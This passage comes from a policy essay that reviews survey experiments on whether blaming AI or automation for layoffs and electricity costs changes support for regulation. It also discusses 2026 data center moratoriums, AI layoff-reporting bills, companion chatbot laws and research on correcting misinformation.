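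The 6.7-point increase is evidence that a political message can raise demand for government action, but not that beliefs about AI's effects caused the increase. The pessimistic statement combined a forecast with a promise to protect workers, and some readers may just have liked the promise. "Intervene" is also broad enough that someone who wanted subsidies for AI companies could have said yes. When participants chose specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, such as stricter regulation or breaking them up. This suggests that reading about the subject at all makes people more supportive of several kinds of policy.

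The average effect also masks differences between countries. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap between Italy and Germany is larger than chance alone would usually produce, although Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar in all three countries.

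About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The groups that had read different statements no longer differed in their support for intervention or for any specific policy. Reading a short text once may not show how people would respond to a real campaign, which repeats the same message for months. The original effects may also be underestimates, since they roughly doubled when the researchers excluded people who had answered several questions about the text incorrectly.

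### Dates and demonstrations

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings about AI have little effect because people think the danger is far off. They split 2,440 Americans into groups and told them that AI able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group got no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally made people no more worried about losing jobs and no more supportive of retraining programs, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views did not differ.

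UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, by itself significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable. If so, campaigners who stress how soon AI will take people's jobs may fail to convince some of their audience.

The study could have missed a modest effect on support for policies. If each of the four groups had 610 people and about half of them supported a policy, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be nearly 6 percentage points, almost as large as the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement. The results are good evidence against a dramatic change in opinion but not against a change of 3 or 4 points.

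Seeing what AI can do may be more persuasive than hearing a date. In an unpublished 2025 study, Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their occupation. An insurance clerk, for instance, might have watched a model process a claim. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution, though they don't give the size of the effect.

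Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found a similar pattern in Spain before chatbots became common. Few people wanted to slow the adoption of technology at work, but those who worried about it were more likely to. There was little sign that they also wanted more compensation for workers who lost out. This makes some sense, because workers who value their jobs may prefer keeping them to being compensated for losing them.

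But support for redistribution does sometimes change. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers information about the probability of losing their jobs in particular occupations, and this changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Their study and Anelli's both made the threat specific to a person's own line of work, which may be why both changed some policy views while Menon and Zhang's general forecast did not. Personal fear can't be the whole explanation, because Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs.

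### The same layoff with and without a cause

The claim that matters most for misattribution is that AI caused something that has already happened, and a forecast, a video and a risk estimate all leave it out. The closest test would be to tell two groups of people about the same layoff, but blame automation in only one group's version.

*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested whether attributing layoffs to automation affects people's support for policies. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a short news-style article about a food manufacturer that was restructuring and had decided to lay off 20% of its workers. One version gave no cause. In another, the company was replacing part of its production with machines. A third group read the article about machines after learning that the World Bank ranks the US government among the most effective in the world.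 Participants then rated six policies.

Naming automation made almost no difference to support for regulating or taxing companies. Ladreit combined the two into one score, which rose by 0.03 standard deviations. With the margin of error, the true effect could range from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.11. Even with a rise of 0.11, a randomly chosen reader of the automation article would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the other article only about 53% of the time. Support for retraining, financial aid, tariffs and immigration limits didn't change significantly either.

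Participants who read that automation had caused the layoffs became more pessimistic about what technology does to American jobs, though not to their own. Ladreit also asked participants whether companies are justified in replacing people with robots if this gives them better work at lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs they can replace. When the article gave no cause for the layoffs, 35.7% said companies were justified. When it named automation, that share was 4.2 points higher. So, on the question closest to regulating automation, naming it as the cause apparently made people slightly less likely to want limits.

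People can believe that AI caused a layoff without blaming the company, which may help explain this result. If a company cuts jobs without giving a reason, people may suspect greed or bad management, but many Americans find a new machine an acceptable reason. The insurance clerk's neighbors could likewise believe a layoff letter that names AI and decide that the company had little choice. Accusing the company of unfairness might have a different effect. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) mentions a British experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which people who felt vulnerable to automation didn't at first want more redistribution, but arguments about how unfair the job losses were could change their minds.

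An experiment by the political scientist Nicole Wu seems to contradict Ladreit's. Ladreit reports that Wu found greater demand for restrictions on companies' use of new technology among people who had read about job losses from automation. But Wu's comparison group didn't read about any layoffs, so some of the increase may have come from reading about job losses, whatever the cause. Because both of Ladreit's groups read about layoffs, her experiment isolates the effect of naming automation as the cause.

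### When people ask for tariffs instead

In 2016, American workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose immigration and free trade. This was true even in occupations such as teaching, firefighting and waiting tables, where imports are hardly a threat. One possible explanation is that workers blamed immigration and trade for a threat that came from automation.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, offers another explanation. Americans generally like technology, even though they worry about losing jobs to it, so they look for other ways to protect workers, such as restrictions on foreigners. A person can correctly blame a machine for threatening her job and still want less immigration, because she expects it to leave more of the remaining jobs for Americans.

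These explanations predict different responses to information. If people oppose trade and immigration because they are mistaken about automation, correcting the mistake should reduce their opposition. Baobao Zhang tried this in three studies. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a far bigger risk to jobs. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the information also didn't raise support for policies to prepare workers for new technology.

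Zhang's participants did not simply ignore the information. Ladreit notes that they corrected their beliefs about how much automation threatens American jobs, yet their policy views stayed the same.

Ladreit thinks mistaken beliefs about causes still explain part of the hostility to foreigners. Among people whose article gave no cause for the layoffs, those who said they had once lost a job to a robot supported restricting immigration more than everyone else did, by 0.42 standard deviations. Among people who read that automation had caused the layoffs, the gap was 0.16. However, both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Also, people who say a robot took their job haven't mistaken the cause of their own layoff, so if they want less immigration, they must have some other reason.

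Chaudoin and Mangini built a mathematical model to show that voters could neglect automation without being misinformed. In their model, new technology or trade makes the country richer but some people poorer. One of their examples works like this:

winners' income = 10 + 1.25 × G − t

losers' income = 10 − 0.25 × G + r

G is the total gain from the new technology or trade, t is what the government takes from the winners, and r is what the losers receive. Some money is lost in the transfer, so r is less than t. If G is 10 and the government does nothing, the winners have 22.5 and the losers have 7.5.

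The government can help the losers by paying them or by restricting whatever harmed them. Suppose a limit on automation reduces G from 10 to 9. The losers gain 0.25, but the winners lose 1.25. Paying the losers 0.25 instead would cost the winners only about 0.28. Someone who cared only about incomes would therefore start with payments, and would turn to restrictions only once payments were so large that much of any extra money was lost.

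Chaudoin and Mangini then add economic nationalism, a wish for the country to produce what it needs and depend less on foreigners. Nationalists value a tariff more because it reduces imports, but they value a limit on American-made robots less because it holds back an industry in which the country is strong. They will therefore favor tariffs when factories move abroad, but payments to the unemployed when American machines replace workers. Limits on automation become more attractive to them if the machines come from abroad.

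Researchers tested this in September and October 2020 on 3,154 Americans, who all read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the company was using American automation, using foreign automation, moving the work to another state or moving it abroad. Participants rated their support for three policies from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated each policy's share of that person's total support.

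| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs on cars | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American automation | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign automation | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Work moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Work moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

Limits on automation got their smallest share of support when American automation was the cause. Total support for the three policies was also no higher than when the work moved to another state. Blaming American automation therefore didn't make people more eager to limit automation, which is consistent with Ladreit's result. Blaming foreign automation raised the share of support for limits by 2.3 points, as the model predicts.

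The differences are small, perhaps partly because only 63% of participants could identify the main cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey. Contrary to one prediction, moving the work abroad didn't clearly raise the share favoring tariffs compared with moving it to another state. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people care who made the technology as well as what it did. Chaudoin and Mangini expect that more automation technology from abroad, for example from China, would increase demand for limits, including on American technology.

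### The missing test

In most of the experiments, researchers told people what automation or AI might do in the future. Only the experiments by Ladreit and by Chaudoin and Mangini varied the cause of a layoff while keeping the layoff itself the same.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers told or showed them | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries | A politician's forecast about jobs, with a promise | Pessimistic version raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, with no effect left two months later |
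| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 Americans | A date when AI could replace workers | None found |
| Zhang | Three studies | Automation's threat to jobs | None found on trade, immigration or help for workers |
| Anelli and colleagues | Workers in various occupations | Videos of AI doing their main task | Affected support for restricting technology, but not for redistribution |
| Golin and Rauh | American workers | Risk of job loss by occupation | Changed preferred taxes and government support |
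| Ladreit | 2,977 Americans | Layoffs with no cause, or caused by automation | No significant effect on support for regulating or taxing companies |
| Chaudoin and Mangini | 3,154 Americans | Layoffs with one of four causes | Limits on automation got their smallest share when American automation was the cause |

A person may respond differently to a forecast of job losses from AI than to a claim about past losses. If she hears that AI will probably take a million jobs next year, she may think a new rule could still prevent some of the losses. But a rule would come too late for workers who had already lost their jobs, so if she hears that AI took a million jobs last year, she may prefer to give those workers financial help. She could also treat last year's losses as a sign of more to come, and then the claim about the past would affect her as a forecast does. To distinguish these responses,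 an experiment would need to measure people's expectations as well as their policy views.

Ladreit gave people a cause for an event they had never heard of, as did Chaudoin and Mangini. Neither study corrected a mistaken belief that people already held. A direct test of misattribution would ask people how many of last year's layoffs AI caused, show a random half of them the best available estimate, and then ask everyone how much AI regulation they want. None of these experiments did this. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk that automation poses to their own jobs, not about what automation has already done.

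Both experiments on causes also took place before the release of ChatGPT and described machines in factories. Americans may be less forgiving of a company that replaces office workers with a chatbot, particularly if they distrust the company that made it. We can also learn little from either experiment about electricity bills, censorship or accidents. A family that blames a data center for its higher bill sees no obvious benefit in return, whereas people who hear about factory robots may think of cheaper goods. Blame could easily have a stronger effect on policy views in such cases.

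The evidence so far suggests that blaming automation for job losses does little by itself to raise demand for regulation. This is fairly well supported for factory layoffs but much less certain for AI. The finding is a problem for both the overreaction view and the blind-spot view, which depend on the assumption that people who blame AI for a harm will want more rules on it. The precautionary view fits the evidence better, since people who see AI as risky are more likely to support regulation, and a warning about the future can raise that support. But no experiment has shown how much of that perceived risk comes from mistaken beliefs about the past.

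Even if mistaken blame had a much larger effect than the two layoff experiments found, correcting it would probably leave most of the demand for regulation in place. Suppose 40% of Americans wrongly blame AI for something, and a correction makes each of them 7 percentage points less likely to want more regulation. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement changed demand for intervention by about that much on average across three countries. Support across the whole population would fall by 2.8 points, from about 66% to 63%. It would drop below half only if the correction made each of those people more than 40 points less likely to want more regulation.

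## Whether mistaken blame misdirects lawmaking

Even if blaming AI barely changes how many people want regulation, it could change which rules they get. A legislator whose voters complain about electricity prices will probably write a law about electricity prices. If the voters are wrong about why prices rose, the law may not address the real cause.

Mistaken blame distorts a law when many people hold a false belief about AI's part in a harm, lawmakers cite that belief, and the rule they adopt addresses the supposed cause better than the real one. Suppose an insurer moves its claims work abroad but tells its clerks that AI took their jobs. The local paper repeats the story, a state senator quotes the paper, and the legislature taxes claims-processing software. The mistake has then led to a tax that does nothing about offshoring, the real cause of the job losses.

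People also adopt good rules because of mistaken beliefs. When Parliament paid for London's new sewers in 1858, most officials thought that foul air spread cholera. The disease spread through drinking water, but the sewers removed the smell and also kept sewage out of much of the water, which helped to end the epidemics. A false belief among lawmakers therefore does not show that a law is bad. Lawmakers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, since a senator may cite a popular belief to support a bill she wanted anyway.

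### Pausing data centers

In February 2026, two New York senators proposed stopping all new permits for at least three years for data centers that can use 20 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 16,000 homes. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026) states in its findings that household electricity rates rose 13% nationwide in 2025, "largely driven by the development of data centers". Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the increase in average rates at 7.1%, though the senators may have used a different measure. Given the price evidence, "largely" is too strong for the country as a whole, although it is closer to the truth in the mid-Atlantic states.

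The senators also cited an analysis in which 70% of the places with rising wholesale prices were within 50 miles of significant data center activity. A circle with a 50-mile radius is about the size of New Jersey, so many places where prices fell may also have been that close to a data center. If 70% of them were, the analysis would show no connection between rising prices and being near a data center.

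This bill relied on an exaggerated belief, but in June the New York legislature passed a different bill, the *responsible data center development act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which opens without findings about what caused past price increases. It would freeze new state environmental permits for a year and create separate electricity rates for large data centers. Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, still mentioned energy bills, along with pollution and natural resources, in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026). Democrats had also acknowledged needing to address voters' concerns before the November election, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*.

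In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a narrower pause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits and exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The legislature's bill had still not reached her in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

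| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York bill | Freezes new state environmental permits for a year at 20 megawatts or more, with separate electricity and water rates | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor in early December |
| New York executive order | Pauses some state environmental permits at 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes a study | Took effect in July 2026 |
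| Maine bill | Temporarily limits some data centers | Vetoed |
| Federal Ratepayer Protection Act | Makes states consider charging data centers for grid upgrades | Passed the House but failed to advance in the Senate in September 2026 |
| Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halts construction until Congress passes AI safeguards | Had few supporters in Congress in July 2026 |

A pause can't lower a bill that went up because of storms or natural gas prices, but it might prevent a future increase. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of new demand to New York's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. A state could reasonably want to study the effects first, even if data centers had never raised anyone's bill.

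A pause protects households from higher prices if serving the data centers would be expensive, but if it would be cheap, households miss out on a saving. Making data centers pay all the costs they add would also protect households, and legislators wouldn't need to know in advance which case they faced.

Charging data centers for the costs they cause is harder when those costs come through higher wholesale prices. New York's bill would use a yearly adjustment to make large data centers pay for any increase in commodity prices "attributable" to them. To calculate the adjustment, regulators would have to estimate what prices would have been without the data centers, which is the hard part of the counterfactual test.

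Maine's governor, Janet Mills, gave a more careful reason for supporting a pause. She vetoed her state's bill because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill, but she called a moratorium appropriate given the effect of massive data centers on electricity rates "in other states" (Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Maine has only nine data centers, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Mills did not blame them for Maine's high bills, so her argument was precautionary.

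The proposed federal moratorium has a different purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. The first finding in the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate), concerns warnings of catastrophe. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for humanity's safety. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported little support for the idea in July.

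A voter who blames data centers for her electricity costs and a senator who fears an AI catastrophe could both support that bill, but they would disagree about when to end the pause. She might be satisfied once data centers paid the full cost of their own power, while he would still want AI safeguards. Mistaken blame could therefore help pass a law whose main purpose has little to do with the voters' complaint.

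### Making data centers pay

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would have encouraged states to use *large-load tariffs*, special electricity prices for very large customers. Under the bill's standard, such a customer would pay the "full, incremental cost" of the power plants and lines needed to serve it. The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 in September, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

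The bill's sponsors mostly avoided claiming that data centers had caused past increases. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said that average bills had risen by more than 18% in a year and a half and that data centers "could" send them higher (Office of Rep. Kathy Castor's *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026)). Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, told the Senate that if Americans believed every new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject projects and China would gain ground (Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026)). His argument does not depend on the belief being true. Husted was also in a close race against an opponent who had attacked his position on data centers.

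Public blame may have had more influence on the bill's scope. The bill originally applied to any customer with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, but in July the committee in charge narrowed it to data centers (Davidson, 2026, *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) objects that a steel mill or chip factory of the same size would put the same demand on the grid. The objection is sound because, if large new customers cause the costs, the narrower bill covers the customers the public blames but not all those responsible. This matters little in practice, however, if nearly all large new customers are data centers.

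The bill was also weak, because it would have required state regulators to consider the standard but not to adopt it. Analysts cited in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) thought it would largely reinforce what states were already doing. Virginia, for example, already has a tariff that makes data centers cover 85% of the cost of new transmission and distribution capacity, according to Castor.

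Senate Democrats called the bill little more than political messaging (National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026)), and one of them, Martin Heinrich, proposed a mandatory rule for all large industrial users. The House bill failed to advance in the Senate on September 30, when 57 senators, including only four Democrats, voted to proceed and 43 voted against (Boudreaux's *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy* (2026)). It needed 60 votes.

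### Counting AI layoffs

Bills on reporting layoffs are less likely to misdirect policy, because they would produce evidence about AI's role instead of relying on assumptions about it. U.S. Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Warner, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labor. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforce every quarter, and the Department of Labor to publish the results.

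Hawley said that AI was "already replacing American workers" and that experts thought it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). The first claim is true of at least some workers, and the second is a forecast. Neither depends on the mistaken idea that AI causes a quarter of layoffs.

The federal reports would also cover positions that companies leave unfilled because they have automated the tasks, according to Fox News. Counting these positions could reveal harm to people looking for their first job, who don't appear in ordinary layoff counts. But a company that hires less may not know how many people it would have hired without AI.

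New York State Senate's *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), a bill from January 2026, would make employers state whether a mass layoff results "in whole or in part" from AI or automation. According to its findings, the state's layoff notices don't currently show this. The labor department had in fact added a checkbox for it ten months earlier, though no company is known to have ticked it, and the bill would make the question part of the law.

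The wording "in part" is better than Challenger's single reason per job, but employers would also have to estimate the percentage of positions affected, if they knew it. The insurer that cut 100 clerks could truthfully report that 70% of the positions were affected, and readers might then wrongly assume that weak sales mattered only for the other 30 jobs.

The reports would also come from employers, who have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role in job losses. An official table of their answers could spread a false figure more effectively than a press release does. The New York bill deals with this partly through a two-year pilot program to check compliance and accuracy. Without such checks, if many employers reported zero, legislators could conclude that AI had eliminated no jobs.

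Another New York bill would help only workers displaced by automation. Such a law would depend much more on correctly identifying the cause of each job loss. If one clerk loses her job to software and another to weak sales, they may need the same help, but only the first would receive it. Employers would also have a reason to deny that software was involved.

### Companion chatbots

Legislators had clearer evidence of AI's involvement when they wrote rules for *companion chatbots*, programs people talk to as they would a friend or partner. California adopted such a law in October 2025, after parents of teenagers who had died by suicide sued chatbot companies. The families had records of the conversations, so nobody had to infer AI's involvement from a company's announcement.

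The records don't show whether the teenagers would have lived without the chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued in a November 2025 court filing that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the program told him more than 100 times to seek help.

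California's law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. This rule is sensible even if chatbots caused none of the deaths, because a company whose users disclose such thoughts has a chance to help them. The law also requires companies to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The case for these reminders depends more on the theory that long conversations, or mistaking a program for a person, do harm.

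On the same day, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. A ban might save lives if the chatbots push vulnerable teenagers toward suicide. But it could take away something that helps a few teenagers if those already in distress are just more likely to use chatbots. Legislators therefore need much better evidence that chatbots cause harm to justify a ban than to require a crisis procedure.

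### Harms that nobody reports

Lawmakers may do nothing about a harm if nobody tells them that AI is involved. Rejected job applicants, for example, may not raise the issue, but New York City regulated hiring software without waiting for them to protest. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools and tell applicants when they use one.

People's failure to notice AI seems to have weakened the law after it passed. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two in about two years. The low number was poor evidence that employers were following the rules, because the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one problem.

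This supports part of the blind-spot view. Experts and advocates can get a rule passed even when the public hasn't noticed the harm, but officials can't rely on applicants to enforce it if the applicants don't know that software ranked them. Regular inspections would depend less on what applicants notice.

### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Some critics think warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms such as biased software. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes how the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

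The headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. However, the experiments measured responses to a few headlines, and months of news coverage could have a different effect.

A survey like this also can't show how legislatures divide their time. A person can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a committee has less time for one when it works on the other. After Heinrich blocked quick passage of the Ratepayer Protection Act, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said its return would depend on how fast senators finished other business. Testing whether data centers crowd out other AI issues would require comparing records of hearings, staff time and votes with what legislators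 would probably have done otherwise.

Attention to one AI risk can also lead lawmakers to address another. In his bill, Sanders uses data centers, which many voters already dislike, to press for a law on AI safety. If layoffs put AI on a committee's agenda, members may also ask about hiring software.

### What officials believe

Officials who know better than their voters could filter out some of the public's mistakes. The best available survey is better evidence of what officials expect from AI than of whether they do this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. It found that 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their community between 2025 and 2050, while 17% expected it to increase them. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to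 68% among Republicans.

Like the public, these officials worried about jobs and supported regulation. But the questions were about the future, so the answers can't show whether officials overestimate the layoffs or price increases that AI has already caused. Both surveys also took place before data centers became a major political issue.

Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI's effects but differed more on policy. For example, Democrats more strongly supported retraining, tougher antitrust rules and audits of hiring software. This suggests that correcting their beliefs about AI would leave much of their policy disagreement in place, as experiments on public opinion also suggest.

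About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They may rely more on what voters and companies tell them, including false claims. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. But by July 2026, at least 20 counties and municipalities in Florida alone had passed or discussed a moratorium on data centers, according to Castor.

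## How to correct false beliefs without causing complacency

A good correction lowers belief in a false claim without lowering belief in true ones. Someone who learns that data centers did little to raise her electricity bill may conclude that people exaggerate the harms of AI in general, and so take less interest in whether software is screening her job applications. Most experiments on beliefs about AI and automation haven't measured a correction's effect on both false and true beliefs.

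### Measuring discernment

*Discernment* is how much more people believe true claims about AI's effects than false ones:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

To measure it, a researcher could ask people to rate a list of claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The true claims might include "Data centers have helped raise electricity costs in the mid-Atlantic states since 2025" and "Voice assistants sometimes record people by accident". The false ones might include "AI causes a quarter of all layoffs". Suppose people give the true claims an average of 60 and the false ones 50, and the researcher then tests three messages, each on a different group.

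| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| "The media exaggerate AI's harms" | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| An explanation of what really caused one harm | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Facts about AI that people had overlooked | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The explanation corrected the error, while the message about the media only lowered belief in everything. But a campaign that measured success by how much worry fell would choose the message about the media, because it lowered average belief in claims of harm by 15 points, compared with 10 for the explanation. Facts about overlooked AI make people both more worried and better informed.

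A higher discernment score isn't always an improvement. A message that lowered average belief in true claims by 5 points, to 55, and in false claims by 30 points, to 20, would score 35, higher than any in the table. But if people hear nine true claims for every false one, they would lose a total of 45 points of belief in the true claims (9 × 5) and only 30 in the false one. Nobody has counted how many of the claims people hear about AI are true, so researchers should report both averages as well as the difference.

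### Warnings that spread doubt

Some common measures against misinformation work like the message about the media. In late 2022, researchers showed about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong imitation Facebook posts with fact-checks, advice on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

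In the United States, fact-checks that stressed who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points, but also in true ones by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation without saying how rare it is lowered belief in both by about the same amount (0.14 and 0.13). Only the fact-checks clearly improved discernment between true and false statements. In Poland, no measure clearly improved discernment, and this kind of news coverage made it worse. In Hong Kong, no measure had a significant effect. In a follow-up survey of the Americans a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared.

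Other experiments, in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, found no such side effect. Corrections there lowered belief in false posts by 0.17 points or less on a four-point scale and didn't change belief in true posts that nobody had corrected.

None of this research was about AI, but it gives some reason to correct specific claims rather than warn people generally about "AI panic" or "AI hype". A general warning doesn't tell people which claims to doubt, so they may doubt all of them a little.

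### Reassurance about jobs

The closest evidence on technology comes from Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. Some read a text saying that digital technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because it can make companies more competitive. The text cited a study of 17 countries in which total hours of work had not changed as companies adopted more of the technology.

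Readers became slightly less worried about rising unemployment, by 0.15 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader would be less worried than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 54% of the time.

The text doesn't seem to have made people complacent about all workers. They worried less about skilled workers but as much as before about unskilled ones, who had in fact done worse in the 17-country study. This is roughly what better discernment would look like, though Arntz and colleagues didn't measure discernment.

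On average, readers wanted as much government help for workers and the poor as the control group did. But the average hides opposite reactions. Among people who already expected technology to make human work more valuable, those who read the text wanted less help. Among people who expected no change, they wanted slightly more. The pessimists worried less about unemployment after reading it but didn't change their views on policy. So the people who responded by wanting less government action were those who had been optimistic to begin with. A correction may do most to encourage complacency among people who never held the false belief. (The survey didn't ask about rules on AI, so it can't show whether support for those would change in the same way.)

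Four weeks later, 2,225 of the American participants answered some of the questions again. By then the control group had also become less worried about unemployment, and the gap between the groups was no longer significant. Arntz and colleagues suspect this was because the comedian John Oliver's television show had covered automation in the meantime and made much the same point as the text. They therefore can't say whether the text had a lasting effect.

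The text was also about the past, and mainly about industrial robots. A reader who concluded from it that chatbots won't reduce employment would be going beyond the evidence. Anyone correcting beliefs about jobs should therefore say which technology and years the correction covers.

### Giving people the real cause

People often keep relying on a claim after learning it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In an early experiment, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint cans and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. About 30% of participants still relied on the paint and gas to answer questions about the fire, even though nearly all of them remembered the correction.

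One explanation is that the correction rules out paint and gas as the cause of the fire without offering another, and many people would rather keep a cause they know to be doubtful than have none. A worker who hears only that AI didn't cause her layoff may keep blaming AI for the same reason.

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether corrections work better when they replace the false claim with a true one. In one experiment, 248 students read about a minibus accident in which the passengers were supposedly elderly. In another, 258 students read about a burglary in which thieves had supposedly taken a minivan. Some then read a vague correction, which said that earlier information was wrong without repeating the false claim. Others read a correction that named the claim. Half of each kind also supplied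 a true replacement, for example that the passengers were schoolchildren. The table shows how many students still gave the false answer at the end.

| Correction | Elderly passengers | Stolen minivan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Vague, no replacement | 96% | 66% |
| Vague, with a replacement | 5% | 15% |
| Names the false claim, no replacement | 38% | 2% |
| Names the false claim, with a replacement | 7% | 2% |

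In the minibus story, a vague correction with no replacement did not help. In the burglary story, naming the false claim was enough for this question, and the replacement added nothing. But when those students answered open questions, more of them said the minivan was stolen than would have guessed it anyway, unless the correction had both named the false claim and replaced it. A correction that does both is therefore the safest choice.

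The students had no reason to care who was on the minibus, but a person who has lost her job may care a great deal about why. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies covering 6,527 people and found that corrections usually don't fully remove a false claim's influence. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. For the insurance clerk whose layoff letter named AI, that source is the company, which has little reason to correct itself.

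Corrections can reduce false beliefs about science even when some of those beliefs remain. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin combined 75 studies of false claims about science and concluded that corrections had, on average, failed. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) showed that they got this result by averaging how much corrections had reduced false beliefs with how much of those beliefs remained. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Counting the 5 pounds lost as a success and the 5 pounds not lost as a failure gives an average of zero, even though the diet worked.

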